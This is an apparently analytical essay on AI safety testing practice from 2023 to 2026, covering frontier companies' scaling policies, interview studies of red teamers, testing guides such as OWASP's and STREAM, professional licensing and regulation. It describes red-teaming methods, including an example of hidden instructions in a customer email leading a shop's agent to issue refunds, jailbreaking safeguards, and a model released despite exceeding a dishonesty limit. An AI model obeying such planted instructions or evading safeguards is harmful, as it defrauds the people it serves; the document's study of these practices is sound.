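Anthropic was the first company to publish such a framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy. It promised to pause if a model approached a danger threshold before the required safeguards were ready. Anthropic dropped that promise on 24 February 2026, and now separates what it will do by itself from what it thinks the whole industry should do.

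Anthropic gave several reasons for easing its safety restrictions. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) argued that if one developer paused while others carried on, those with the weakest protections would set the pace. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* quotes an Anthropic executive as saying that unilateral commitments made no sense "if competitors are blazing ahead". Anthropic also thought that one company could not achieve the strictest security measures alone, and that American politics had turned against regulation.

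Another reason was that Anthropic had expected to see clearly when a model crossed a threshold, but often could not. Its models passed most of the quick biology tests, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but the tests were not good enough to show that the risk was high either. Every safety framework has this problem. If nobody can agree on what a test result means, a company cannot easily keep a promise to act on it, and outsiders cannot easily enforce that promise.

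Competition is a less convincing reason to drop the promise, because Anthropic's policy already allowed for it. Williams and Freund write in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* that the first version had an exception for an "extreme emergency", which the second version made much broader. It let Anthropic lower its safeguards if a competitor was about to pass the same threshold without equivalent ones. Williams and Freund still prefer the new policy to relying on the exception, which would have tempted Anthropic to argue that its models added little to the existing risk. They also report that Anthropic worried the old policy discouraged it from admitting that a model had crossed a threshold, because doing so would trigger burdensome measures.

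Many people had believed the promise was firmer than its wording. Holden Karnofsky, who led the revision, acknowledged in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026) that it had been easy to get that impression and that Anthropic was responsible for it. One commenter on the post recalled Anthropic employees saying more than a dozen times that the policy was binding. If that memory is accurate, some staff thought they owed the public more than the company had formally promised.

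The revision did not reduce Anthropic's existing safeguards, and in some ways it increased reporting. Anthropic promised a risk report every three to six months, covering some models that only its staff use, and a public list of nonbinding safety goals. It also promised to make a significant effort to match any rival's more effective safeguards if the cost was similar. However, an outside review of a risk report is required only in narrow circumstances. Version 3.1 later clarified that Anthropic remained free to pause whenever it thought this appropriate, but this did not commit the company to pausing.

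Williams and Freund feared that others would copy the weaker promises without the extra reporting. But OpenAI had moved in the same direction ten months earlier. According to Kahn and Nolan, it said in April 2025 that it would consider releasing a model with a "critical" risk if a competitor had already released a similar one. It also stopped assessing models before release for persuasion, the ability to manipulate people. The chief executives of Google DeepMind and Anthropic have both suggested that no company can slow down alone without help from regulators.

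A company can also keep a threshold in its policy and ignore it. In August 2025 xAI published a framework that set a limit of 50% for dishonesty on MASK. The following week it released Grok Code Fast 1, which scored 71.9%, as a critic noted in *xAI's new safety framework is dreadful*. xAI said the result was not a serious concern because people would use the model for programming and not as a general assistant. It had run the test and published the score, as its peers expected, but the score did not affect the release.

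In 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI each endorsed the option of slowing or pausing frontier development, and Google DeepMind's chief executive expressed support. The Future of Life Institute noted that these offers applied only if several leading companies, in countries including the United States and China, stopped at the same time under terms everyone could verify. No company offered to stop first, so in Granovetter's terms each had a threshold above zero.

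## What the people who do the testing report, 2024 to 2026

Before xAI released a model that exceeded the company's own limit for dishonesty, someone had tested it and recorded the score. Outsiders seldom hear from the people who run such tests. In *The Human Factor in AI Red Teaming*, Zhang, Milton and colleagues (2024) observed that non-disclosure agreements often hide red teaming, and that few researchers, if any, had studied it. The paper's co-authors included the leaders of red teaming at OpenAI and Microsoft.

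Four interview studies published between 2024 and 2026 cover 63 people who attack AI systems, make test sets or use the results. Some interviewees described testing as a duty, even though their organisations treated it as a hurdle before launch.

### Testing as the last hurdle

Ren and colleagues interviewed 17 people in China, of whom five were university researchers and only two were women. One interviewee compared red teams to security guards who keep AI safe and reliable. Another found the work "very meaningful" because he was testing a system's defences rather than stealing from it.

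Their organisations often made this attitude hard to act on. Eleven participants said that red teaming began only after developers had built the software, and four said it sometimes began just before release. By then a serious fault is expensive to repair. One red teamer described attacking an AI weather forecasting system. When his team invented weather disasters, the project's leaders liked the results enough to consider using them for publicity. The team then got in through a back door and paused the sensors that fed the system. The leaders were furious and ordered the team to stop. The weakness was in the system's basic design, and the defenders had no way to fix it.

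On another project, a boss hinted on the fifth day of testing that the red team should let the defenders win, to avoid trouble later. Managers on both projects disapproved of people for following the norm too well, although a norm is enforced by disapproval of those who break it.

Ren and colleagues call this reaction resistance. They call a second problem "mediocracy", when a company does only enough to satisfy its regulator. One expert who tested a government chatbot received a list of four to five thousand sensitive terms, then wrote prompts to see whether the chatbot would repeat any. At a social media company, four testers divided up a similar list and discussed nothing beyond it. An engineer at an online retailer said her company would "aim to be the second least" compliant on safety. She reasoned that regulators would pursue a less compliant company, and that being the safest would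 give customers a poorer product.

This is fairly direct evidence that the practice was decoupled from its goal. The companies did run tests, but a chatbot can avoid every term on a list and still mislead a child or give dangerous medical advice. The finding may not apply as well elsewhere, because government agencies had helped compile the list and companies in other countries face different minimum requirements.

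The third problem, inertia, can affect even testers who have their managers' full support. Testers who work beside the developers know how the model was trained and tend to look for faults where the developers expect them. One manager told testers to ignore any attack already described online, because engineers would have fixed it. If the manager was wrong, the team would miss the attacks that outsiders could most easily copy.

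Most of these accounts come from testers, who may be quicker than their managers to blame management. The managers might have said that they stopped an attack because it had already shown what it was meant to show. *The Normalization of Deviance in AI Development* argues that commercial pressure makes safety work look like an obstacle at frontier companies too, and that researchers' concerns may not reach the people who decide on releases. As evidence, it cites the public departures of safety researchers, who are probably more critical than those who stayed.

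### What a benchmark score decides

Benchmark scores have more authority in universities than in companies. For *More than Marketing?* (2024), Hardy, Reuel and colleagues interviewed 19 people in the United States that September. Eight worked in research, eight on products and three in policy, and at least 16 were men. The leader of a research team said that a paper whose method doesn't beat the benchmark "won't get published". Researchers therefore have to report scores even if they don't trust them.

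People who worked on products used scores mainly as a warning. Engineers might look for a mistake when a score dropped, but a rise did not prove that a model was ready. One scientist recalled late nights when results were worse than expected and the team tried to fit in a newer version of the model before release. The scientist also became nervous when colleagues wanted to launch a model based on a benchmark.

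The participants disagreed about how much a bad score matters. A software developer reported never having seen anyone launch a model, or decide against launching one, because of a benchmark. A research engineer said a very poor result could be a "hammer blow" that ended a project. Both could be right about their own workplaces, but Hardy and colleagues kept the participants anonymous, so readers cannot tell whether the difference is between companies or between research projects and finished products.

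One engineer compared benchmark scores to body weight, which is useful for following one person from week to week but is little help in judging which of two people is healthier. Similarly, a score can show that a model has improved without showing that it is good enough for a particular job. Several participants had therefore built private tests around their own products. One who worked on safety needed to test whether the model followed his company's content policy, which no public benchmark covered.

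Li and colleagues found the same preference among people who make safety benchmarks. They interviewed five benchmark developers, four of them working in industry, between November 2025 and January 2026. Those in industry said they evaluated their own systems using red teaming, records of real use and user feedback, rather than published benchmarks.

One of the five developers thought companies often developed safety benchmarks as part of a "PR campaign", because a bad score had no particular consequences. He was the only one who regularly updated his benchmark. He expected models to absorb any published question, so he estimated an expiry date for each dataset. The other four had not updated theirs since publication and had no plans to. Researchers get credit for publishing a benchmark, but the developers had little reason to maintain one. One had meant to update his, but lost the incentive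 because he never learned whether anybody was using it.

A sample of five people recruited through professional contacts and social media cannot show how common these habits are. But the finding that companies rely on private tests is more credible because Hardy and colleagues had found the same thing in a larger group more than a year earlier.

If this pattern holds at frontier developers, their staff rely on private tests rather than the scores in their launch announcements. Private tests can reflect what customers actually do and avoid some of the validity problems of public safety benchmarks, but a company can also make them easier without anyone outside noticing. Developers rarely publish enough about these tests for outsiders to judge them.

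### How testers learn the work

No common course or qualification teaches people to red-team an AI model, and they learn largely from earlier testers' work, including datasets. For *Red Teaming LLMs as Socio-Technical Practice*, Alvarado Garcia, Wan and colleagues (2026) interviewed 22 people in eight countries who worked with red-teaming datasets, which are collections of prompts meant to draw harmful replies from a model. All had a background in computer science. Fifteen were PhD students, one was at high school, and only three worked in industry. Twelve had made their own datasets and ten had reused existing ones.

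Suppose a student invents a new way to get past a chatbot's safeguards. To measure how well it works, she needs a set of requests that the chatbot should refuse. She uses AdvBench, a popular set of about 500, because reviewers will want to compare her results with those of earlier papers that used it. She applies her method to each request and reports the share that the chatbot answers. In her paper, "harm" therefore means whatever AdvBench includes, and the next student may use the same set because she did.

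One participant said they chose a dataset because earlier papers in the same research community had used it, and two said they had few alternatives at the time. Others took their definition of harm from software. One used OpenAI's moderation tool to pick out hostile prompts, so the company's definition of harm affected which prompts went into an academic test.

People who reuse a dataset inherit its faults. One participant found that BeaverTails, another common set, listed more than 100 harmful actions, but that most were rewordings of the same few. This repetition can badly distort results. If 60 of 100 prompts are versions of one request, an attack that works only on that request will appear to succeed 60% of the time. A few participants objected to parts of the datasets they reused. One removed 100 prompts about copyright from a dataset because he disagreed with its labels. But Alvarado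 Garcia and colleagues found that participants rarely challenged a dataset's definitions of harm.

Methods spread the same way. One participant entered a red-teaming competition in 2024 at NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, and later adopted its way of checking results, first with a machine, then with a set of rules and finally by eye. Another began using language models as judges, a practice he borrowed from security researchers, although he found that the same judge could give the same prompt different scores. In one of the Chinese teams, a tester discovered that ChatGPT could turn one false story into many convincing versions, and all his colleagues adopted the technique.

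DiMaggio and Powell would call much of this mimetic, since people copy each other when nobody is sure what a good red-teaming test looks like. Reviewers' demand for comparable results adds a more normative pressure. Both can spread a narrow method as easily as a good one. Of the 22 participants, 19 tested only single prompts, even though some knew that a model may refuse a request at first but grant it after a longer conversation. None had worked with an expert from outside computer science on red teaming. One admitted that only a professional could say whether a model's instructions for making poison gas were accurate.

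Training inside companies seems to be thin as well. Gillespie, Shaw and colleagues (2024), in *AI red-teaming is a sociotechnical challenge*, write that employees who red-team usually understand the technology but may know little about the languages, history, law or ethics involved, and that companies do not reward them for learning. The essay is by four Microsoft researchers, who drew on their earlier studies rather than inside information about the company. Red teamers in one of those studies described their methods as intuitive and developed over time.

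Hardy and colleagues offer a reason why people keep using tests they doubt. They draw on a theory of technology adoption in which one factor is whether a person thinks that important others expect them to use the technology. Benchmarks did well on this factor because they were widely accepted, but people in product and policy work did not find them informative enough. Like the Oregon landlords, these people may each privately doubt the benchmarks while assuming that their colleagues trust them. This is a guess, because the interviewers did not ask participants what they thought their colleagues believed.

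### Who does the work

Gillespie and colleagues describe a mixed workforce. Large companies have salaried red teams and ask other employees to help. They also bring in outside experts, some of whom receive free use of the model or a useful credential instead of money. Other testers are crowdworkers, volunteers and, increasingly, contractors overseas. Employees have the most job security but may not be free to refuse an assignment or speak publicly about what they find. Contractors may have fewer legal protections and little chance of promotion.

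In the Chinese study, red teamers were often junior. On a government project, six of them faced 17 senior engineers defending the system. Another team consisted of four part-time interns. Their junior status probably contributes to the resistance Ren and colleagues found, because an intern who reports a design fault is telling senior colleagues to redo months of work.

One participant said her managers had gradually given women all the testing for AI-generated pornography. The team had been mostly male, but some of the men found the material upsetting and left or moved to other work, and managers thought women were less likely to quit. This is one person's account of one company, but earlier research similarly found that companies often gave AI ethics work to women and treated it as a low-status chore.

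### The cost to red teamers

Looking for harmful output can be distressing. Between June and August 2023, Zhang, Amores and colleagues surveyed 67 people who moderated content, labelled data or red-teamed AI systems, and interviewed 22 (*AURA*, 2024). Nine of those surveyed and seven of those interviewed did red teaming. Four of the researchers worked at Microsoft Research.

Some participants described moral injury, the distress of acting against one's own values. One read white supremacist blogs to learn their language, then used it to test a model. Zhang and colleagues found that people who were better at making a model misbehave could feel worse about having done it. One tester preferred prepared prompts because it was reassuring not to have written them.

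The survey's numbers are less alarming than some of the interviews. Red teamers spent a median of 15 hours a week on such content, while most of the whole group spent 30 to 40. Average sleep quality was between fair and good, and nightmares and intrusive thoughts were rare. People who worked longer without a break tended to sleep worse, with a correlation of 0.43, but a survey taken at one time cannot show which caused which. Everyone had access to professional support such as therapy. Five of the nine red teamers had used it, compared with 72% of the whole group, but two more users would have put the red teamers ahead.

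In China, by contrast, Ren and colleagues reported that most companies offered no formal psychological support. Testers relied on one another or kept quiet.

In *When Testing AI Tests Us*, Pendse, Meyerhoff and colleagues (2025) argue that red teaming carries a risk that content moderation does not, because red teamers play the villain and help to make harmful content rather than just looking at what someone else made. They call this "interactional labor" and look to other jobs with similar demands, such as acting, therapy and war photography, for ways to protect red teamers.

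Pendse and colleagues collected no new data from red teamers, so their case depends partly on analogies. In one experiment they cite, volunteers who had to give electric shocks to a character in virtual reality showed physical signs of stress, even though they knew she was not real. When she communicated only by text, the signs were weaker but still present. People red-team most chatbots in writing, so the text-only result is probably the better guide to that work, though testers of image and video generators may have a harder time.

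These papers are not fully independent of one another. Jina Suh of Microsoft Research co-authored *AURA*, the papers by Pendse and Gillespie, and *The Human Factor in AI Red Teaming*. The later papers draw their evidence about red teamers largely from *AURA* and from press accounts by people who had done the work. Pendse and colleagues acknowledge that Anthropic's crowdworkers felt positively about their tasks. Those workers could avoid topics that upset them, which employees cannot always do.

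A lack of complaints is not reassuring either. Nobody used the therapists on call at the DEF CON event, and the organisers took this as a sign of safety. Gillespie and colleagues reply that people may avoid therapists because of stigma, or may not realise they need one.

Companies have begun to accept some responsibility for how testers are treated. OpenAI's published approach to outside red teaming recommends mental health resources, fair pay and informed consent. In 2024, four of Meta's red teamers asked a DEF CON audience to "be kind to your red teams!" But the promises companies made to governments in the White House and Seoul commitments covered model testing and set no standard for how companies treat testers.

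### Watching the work

The four interview studies reveal little about the companies that matter most. Alvarado Garcia et al. invited 16 people from industry, and only three (19%) accepted, compared with 32% of the other people they invited. Hardy et al. and Li et al. interviewed people in industry but did not name their employers. Some may have worked at OpenAI, Anthropic or Google DeepMind, but readers cannot tie any finding to those companies.

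People also like to appear competent, as Li and colleagues point out about their own interviews. A tester who calls the work a duty may be giving the expected answer. Reports of weak testing are more credible, because an engineer who says her company aims to be second-worst has little to gain by inventing it. However, people with a grievance may also have been more willing to talk.

Observation would avoid some of these problems but is difficult to arrange. Alvarado Garcia and colleagues explain that companies treat red teaming as confidential and that academics usually keep their projects private until publication. They also preferred interviews because watching people does not reveal their reasons. They read each participant's papers and datasets beforehand and asked about specific choices to make idealised answers less likely.

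A researcher who followed one team through a whole product launch could learn things that interviews miss. She could count how many faults testers reported, how many the developers fixed and how many delayed the release. She could also see which tests the team dropped as the deadline approached and, most importantly, whether colleagues objected when an engineer skipped a test. None of the four studies systematically recorded those reactions.

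The engineers might behave better with an observer in the room, though they would find this hard to keep up for months. She could also compare what they told her with the company's records of faults and repairs. But to see those records she would probably have to sign a non-disclosure agreement, and the company could then have a say in what she published.

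## Writing the practice down: guides, standards and codes, 2023 to 2026

Most of the testers in the interview studies had learned their methods from colleagues or earlier papers. People who learn this way depend on the colleagues they happen to have, and outsiders cannot check their work against unwritten rules. In 2025 and 2026 several groups published testing guides for different readers, but few are specific enough to be used to show that a company has fallen short.

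### Four guides

The Frontier Model Forum, the industry body of the largest developers, has published a series of technical reports on how to put safety frameworks into practice. One of these, *Third-Party Assessments* (2025), explains what outsiders can add. They can check the developer's work by repeating its tests or reviewing its reasoning, test the model with their own methods, or provide expertise or extra staff during a busy period. A system card might describe any of this as outside testing, even though a specialist who builds a test for the company is not checking its conclusions.

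The report has some practical advice, for example that assessors who cannot repeat every test usually concentrate on surprising results and those close to a threshold. But most of it describes what member companies do or have considered doing, without requiring them to do it, and companies can decide for themselves when to involve outsiders and how deeply.

OWASP, a non-profit software security foundation, published its *GenAI Red Teaming Manual Version 1.0* in October 2026 for people who carry out red-team attacks. The manual divides the work into eight phases: planning, reconnaissance, attack surface mapping, exploitation, persistence, impact assessment, reporting and remediation.

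Suppose a red team is attacking a shop's AI agent, which reads customers' emails and can issue refunds. In the planning phase, the team and the shop agree on rules for what the team may attack, a step that earlier papers on AI red teaming had left out. The team then finds out which model and tools the agent uses, and maps every route by which an outsider could send it text. To exploit a weakness, the team might send an email with hidden instructions to pay a refund. It could test for persistence by checking whether the agent still follows those instructions the next day, then estimate how much a thief could steal. Finally, the team reports the flaw and the shop fixes it.

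In July 2026 government institutes from nine countries and the European Union published *Best Practice*, advice for outside evaluators, especially new ones, through the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. It covers only tests graded by software, and leaves out red teaming, trials with human volunteers and how to interpret results.

Its most concrete advice is to divide the questions into separate sets. Testers often adjust their prompts to get a model's best work. If they then report the score on the same questions, the score is partly the result of choosing prompts that happened to do well on them. The guidance calls this one of the most common and consequential mistakes. It suggests using two to five questions for exploration, 70–80% for adjusting the prompts and 20–30% for the final score. Bledsoe kept training and test data apart in the 1960s for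 a similar reason.

On a 100-question test, however, the final score might depend on only 25 questions. A model that got 20 of them right would score 80%, but chance in which questions were selected could easily move that score by 16 percentage points in either direction. According to the guidance, its percentages are a rule of thumb, and the number of questions in each group usually matters more.

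The remaining guide, *STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025), is for people who write or read system cards. It lists 28 items that developers should disclose about benchmarks of a model's ability to help make chemical or biological weapons. Some of its authors work at METR and SecureBio, which run their own tests of models.

| Guide | Authors | Main readers | Subject | Can outsiders tell whether a company follows it? |
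|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frontier Model Forum report | Developers' industry body | Developers | Uses of outside assessment | Hardly, since it sets no requirements |
| OWASP manual | Security non-profit | Red teamers | Attacks on models, applications and agents | Only if they can see the red team's records |
| International network's guidance | Government institutes | Outside evaluators | Automated tests, mostly of ability | Only if the evaluator publishes its methods |
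| STREAM | Researchers and evaluators | Developers and readers of system cards | Reports on chemical and biological benchmarks | Yes, from the system card |

### What STREAM would ask of one report

A system card might say only that a model scored 47% on a test of laboratory knowledge, lower than human experts. McCaslin and colleagues use sample text, some of it about an invented model called Apex 2.7, to show what such a card leaves out. The samples describe more than one imaginary test, but the table treats them as a single report. If people grade the answers and human experts take the same test, 23 of the 28 items apply. The other five cover automated grading and tests with no human comparison.

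| What the report must disclose | What the samples disclose |
|---|---|
| **Relevance to a threat** | |
| Who might misuse the model, and how | A small group with about $15,000 and at most an undergraduate science degree, trying to make a dangerous pathogen |
| Which scores would be strong evidence | Below 60%, the model lacks the ability; otherwise, more testing |
| An example question and answer | One of average difficulty, with dangerous details removed |
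| **Questions and grading** | |
| Number of questions | 48, all used |
| Format and scoring | Written laboratory procedures, one point per correct step |
| Who wrote and checked the grading guide | Two microbiologists wrote it and two others checked it |
| Who graded the answers | Five microbiologists with two hours' training |
| How they graded | Three per question, not knowing whether a person or a model wrote the answer |
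| How far they agreed | 0.81, where 1 is perfect agreement |
| **Getting the model's best work** | |
| Versions tested | A near-final one without safeguards and the released one |
| Safeguards, and attempts to get round them | Three safeguards, and 47 jailbreaking techniques developed over six weeks |
| Prompts, tools and limits | Scientific databases, and the best of five answers |
| **Results** | |
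| Score | Average 47.3%, best run 68.8% |
| Uncertainty and number of runs | 42.1% to 52.5%, from ten runs |
| Results under other conditions | 63.7% with extra software, higher limits and the best of five attempts |
| **Human comparison** | |
| Who took the test | 15 experts with doctorates, mostly in the United States |
| Their score | Average 62%, with a range of 51.7% to 72.3% for uncertainty |
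| Their working conditions | Eight hours, internet access, $200 an hour and bonuses |
| **Interpretation** | |
| Conclusion | Medium risk, with closer monitoring but no delay |
| What would have changed it | Any three of five results, which the company gave British and American officials in advance |
| Forecast | Users will get about 1.3 times the performance within four months |
| Time to consider the results | Two weeks |
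| Disagreements | Three of eight safety staff objected to the risk rating |

The model's average of 47.3% is well below the 60% line, but under more generous conditions it scored 63.7%, above that line and slightly above the experts' average. A system card that gave only the first figure would be accurate but misleading, because readers might conclude that the model lacked the ability.

STREAM would also help readers compare tests. For its model o3, OpenAI changed ProtocolQA, a published multiple-choice test, so that the model had to write its own answers. OpenAI said this made the test harder and more realistic, but anyone who compared the new score with older multiple-choice scores would be misled. STREAM requires developers to explain such changes.

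Each item earns one point, half a point or nothing. McCaslin and colleagues consider a report too thin for independent scrutiny unless it fully satisfies every item. A company can withhold dangerous details without losing points if it gives them to an independent body, such as a government institute, and that body vouches for them in the report.

STREAM grades only the reporting, so a badly designed test could get full marks. Companies might also learn to fill in the form without revealing much. *What information should AI evaluators share?*, a post from Canada's innovation department (ISED), warns that rigid templates can encourage gaming. In STREAM, McCaslin and colleagues try to prevent this by asking specific questions, such as whether anyone independently reviewed the answer key, because broader questions are easier to answer vaguely. ISED also wants evaluators to declare any conflict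 of interest. AEF-1, a separate standard for evaluators' independence, covers that subject.

### Shared software

Testers can follow good practice without reading these guides if their software builds it in. In May 2024 Britain's AI Security Institute released Inspect, the software it uses for many of its own tests, for free. Inspect runs a test on a model, scores the answers and keeps a detailed record. It works with models from different companies, so testers do not have to rebuild a test for each one.

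The AI Security Institute's *Releasing AISI’s Engineering Playbook* reports that Inspect has more than 240 contributors and a companion library of over 200 ready-made evaluations. Apollo Research, a third-party evaluator, dropped its own software after trying Inspect for three months. METR had published a format for writing test tasks so that other groups could run them, but has since built its testing platform on Inspect. These examples come from the institute's own announcement, and the institute had no reason to include groups that tried Inspect and disliked it.

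The international network recommends keeping full records of every test and using shared software such as Inspect or Moonshot, a similar tool from Singapore. Inspect users get full records with little extra work. Shared software also reduces the cost of testing, which is one reason a company might skip testing.

People may use Inspect only because it is convenient, without disapproving of anyone who uses something else. But if a test takes an afternoon to run instead of a month, colleagues have more reason to ask why a developer skipped it. Shared software can also spread bad practice, since people may choose a test just because it is available, as students did with AdvBench. A fault in the software could affect many organisations' results at once.

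### Should AI engineers need a licence?

A guide does little to help a tester whose boss wants to drop the test. Chinmayi Sharma, a law professor at Fordham University, thinks a licence would help. In *Setting a Higher Bar* (2023), Sharma argued that engineers should need one to build AI, as doctors do to practise medicine. A board would set the requirements, and engineers who broke the profession's rules could face a fine, suspension or the loss of their licence. People harmed by careless work could sue for malpractice.

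Sharma calls the licence a "shield" against employers. A hospital may want to cut its budget, but it cannot make doctors commit malpractice. In the Chinese interview study, a manager hinted that a red team should let the defenders win. If the testers had been licensed, they could have replied that doing so would put their licences at risk, and the company might have been liable too.

She also argues that a law requiring red teaming cannot prescribe how to do it well, because the best methods keep changing. Engineers could update their own rules faster than legislators could amend a statute.

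Critics say that AI engineering has no settled standards for a board to enforce. Choi, another law professor, notes in the abstract of *AI Malpractice* (2024) that people who want AI builders to owe special duties to the public disagree about what those duties are. Sharma argues in *AI's Hippocratic Oath* (2025), a longer version of her argument, that the lack of settled standards is a reason to create a profession, because its institutions would push engineers to agree. She points out that doctors prescribe some drugs without knowing why they work, and that even crude rules can prohibit the worst conduct.

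The dispute affects who pays when an AI system causes harm. Suppose a chatbot recommends a fatal dose of medicine. Under strict liability, the developer pays however careful it was. Under ordinary negligence, it pays if it was less careful than a reasonable developer. Under a malpractice standard, the court asks whether the engineers did what competent colleagues customarily do, and experts testify about that custom. Choi favours strict liability for now. Later, Choi would have courts use the malpractice standard where experts cannot agree and engineers must use their judgement, and ordinary negligence where experts agree on basic precautions.

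If the standard is based on custom, an engineer who tests carelessly may still meet it when everyone else is careless too. Choi's approach avoids this problem. Sharma sees the malpractice standard partly as protection for engineers, since AI is unpredictable and can fail despite good work. Both points are reasonable, but Sharma's argument depends on the profession first developing good customs.

Licensing can also keep out competitors without improving the work. Sharma concedes that some licences make little sense, noting that American cosmetologists need on average ten times as many days of training as emergency medical technicians. Medical boards often lack the staff and money to discipline bad doctors. She recommends a well-funded federal board with as many members from outside the profession as practising engineers. Another agency, such as the Federal Trade Commission, could enforce the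 rules. These measures might work, but they would require the government to supervise the profession, and Sharma wants a profession partly because she doubts the government's expertise.

It is also unclear whether the licence would cover testers, because Sharma would let the board decide whether testing a model counts as AI engineering. Many red teamers are interns, crowdworkers or volunteers, and some find faults because they do not think like engineers. Requiring a licence would force many of them to stop, but exempting them might leave them with no protection against a manager who wanted to hide their results.

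### A code for safety research

Navaie's pilot study found no independent checks in ten papers on AI safety. In July 2026, Navaie proposed a remedy, a code of eight principles for such research that include independent verification and a careful account of what remains uncertain. The code needs no licensing board; journals, conferences, funders and laboratories would score research against it on a three-level scale. A separate four-level scale sets out how much researchers should disclose when details are dangerous or commercially sensitive.

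The code calls for more evidence when a failure would be more severe or harder to reverse. It is meant to make safety claims easier for others to check. It does not certify that a system is safe, since no finite set of tests could do that for a system that can receive almost any input.

Navaie tried the scoring on eight published papers. Agreement between scorers was 0.79, on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than chance. Anthropic's reviewers reached at most 0.55 when they judged whether attacks had succeeded. This suggests that people can apply the code consistently, but the sample is small, and the result does not show that research following the code is more reliable. The papers scored near zero on the principle about uncertainty, which requires a structured list of unknowns and an estimate of the remaining risk, though nine of the ten papers in the pilot study had discussed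 their limitations in prose.

Journals and funders could enforce such a code because they already decide what to publish and support. Reviewers made benchmark scores almost compulsory in this way, though no licence or law required them. But they have much less influence over a company that publishes its safety claims in a system card.

### Do codes change what engineers do?

An experiment with an older code gives some reason for doubt. The Association for Computing Machinery (ACM), a professional society, adopted a code of ethics in 1972 and revised it in 2018. *Does ACM's Code of Ethics Change Ethical Decision Making in Software Development?* (McNamara, Smith and Murphy-Hill, 2018) tested the code's effect on 63 students and 105 professional developers. Participants imagined joining a company as a lead developer and decided what to do in 11 situations. About half read a short version of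 the code and could open the full text. The others learned only that the company had strong ethical standards.

The code made no statistically significant difference in any of the 11 situations. One was based on the Volkswagen scandal, in which engineers wrote software that reduced a car's pollution only during official tests. Among professionals, 21 of the 49 who had seen the code chose to write such software, compared with 21 of the 56 who had not. This result is especially relevant to AI testing because the developers were choosing whether to cheat on an official emissions test.

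With about 50 professionals in each group, the experiment could easily have missed a modest effect, such as a difference of ten percentage points. The comparison group had also heard that the company cared about ethics, so the experiment tested whether the code added anything to that message. In other fields, several studies found that people made fewer unethical choices when they had a code, while others found no effect. Murphy-Hill still called it "an admirable thing" for the ACM to maintain its code, according to NC State (2018), the university where the researchers worked.

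Knowing about a real case seemed to matter more. None of the 19 students who mentioned the Volkswagen scandal afterwards had chosen to write the cheating software, compared with 12 of the other 44. Students who follow the news may differ in other ways, so knowing about the scandal may not have caused their choice. Still, the result is a reason to teach new testers about cases such as xAI's release of a model that failed the company's own honesty limit.

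The imaginary developers also faced no penalty for ignoring the code, and they did not know what their colleagues would do. A norm in Bicchieri's sense depends on people's expectations of one another, and people can learn a rule by reading a code but not whether others take it seriously. The experiment is therefore stronger evidence against only publishing a code than against Sharma's licence or Navaie's scoring by reviewers, which both attach consequences to breaking the rules.

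### Who writes the standards

Companies that help write the standards they are judged by have a reason to keep those standards easy to meet. The Frontier Model Forum's report says that outside assessments "do not replace" a company's own safety work, and it recommends them mostly "where appropriate". Even STREAM reflects some of the companies' preferences. The 23 experts who reviewed a draft included people from frontier companies, and McCaslin and colleagues changed or removed items that people familiar with the companies' tests considered too sensitive.

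McCaslin and colleagues give examples of what can happen when companies control the evidence. Tobacco companies funded flawed research that made smoking look safe, and the drug company Merck obscured worrying data about its painkiller Vioxx for years. A stricter reporting standard would have made such dishonest reporting harder.

The usual reply is that only the companies have enough experience. The Frontier Model Forum points out that a developer's staff know its systems best and that few outside organisations can assess them rigorously and securely. Sharma adds that engineers are more likely to follow rules they helped to write. A standard written without them might also require tests that nobody can finish before a launch, or make companies publish instructions that would help an attacker.

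But companies no longer have all the relevant experience. METR, SecureBio and the government institutes have run their own tests, and their staff helped write STREAM and the international network's guidance. Developers' knowledge is a good reason to consult them about what is practical, but it does not entitle them to decide how much the public learns. In the United States, the Securities and Exchange Commission enforces accounting standards, even though accountants know more about accounting than officials do.

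Anyone can grade a published system card against STREAM without the developer's permission. McCaslin and colleagues tried their scoring on several real reports while developing it, but the scored example in their paper was an invented report, so readers could not use it to compare companies.

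## Testing norms and government regulation, 2023 to 2026

Between 2023 and 2026 the European Union, California and New York turned parts of frontier developers' existing practice into legal duties, while the British government and, for the most part, the US federal government only asked companies to cooperate. Legal duties are harder for a developer to ignore than criticism that its system card falls short of a guide such as STREAM. Judges can also consider an industry's normal practice when deciding whether a company was careless.

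### Laws that borrow from practice

Article 55 of the EU AI Act requires developers to evaluate general-purpose models with "systemic risk" using "standardised protocols and tools reflecting the state of the art", which includes "conducting and documenting adversarial testing". It doesn't list specific tests, and any such list might have been out of date within a year. The Act presumes that a model has systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ calculations. The duty took effect on 2 August 2025. A year later, the European Commission gained the power to fine companies that ignore it up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

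In July 2025, the European Commission published a code of practice drafted by outside experts. Signatories promise to adopt a state-of-the-art safety framework, which the code defines as one that "goes beyond best practice" (quoted in METR 2025). Under this definition, "state of the art" means the best test anyone has devised, rather than what competent companies usually do. The code is voluntary, but following it gives a company a recognised way to show that it obeys the AI Act. Companies that don't follow it must convince the Commission by other means. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed the code, Meta refused, and xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security.

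Much of the code was already familiar to these companies. Under it they set risk thresholds, test models against those thresholds and plan safeguards, as they do under their own frameworks. *Mapping Industry Practices to the EU AI Act’s GPAI Code of Practice* (Stelling, Yang and colleagues, 2025) matched the code's measures to existing company practices.

The stricter definition could matter a great deal. Suppose nine companies give outside testers two weeks with a new model and a tenth gives them six. A rule based on common practice would require two weeks from every company, while a rule based on the leading edge might require six. The stricter rule helps the careful company by making its rivals catch up. But it also gives companies a reason to hide improvements, since anything one company does better may become mandatory for all.

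California Legislature's *SB 53* (2025), which took effect in January 2026, built on the companies' own promises. Legislators noted that major developers had already made safety frameworks "an industry best practice" but that some reported too little. The main duties apply to developers that have trained a model with more than 10²⁶ calculations and have revenue above $500 million a year. Each must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks, meaning those that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage. When it releases a model, it must also publish a summary of its risk assessments, their results, and the extent of outside evaluators' involvement, which can be included in a system card.

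SB 53 also requires a company to follow its own framework. When xAI released a model that exceeded the company's own limit for dishonesty in August 2025, it faced only criticism. If a company covered by SB 53 did the same today, California's attorney general could seek a penalty of up to $1 million, provided a court accepted that the limit was part of the company's plan for catastrophic risk.

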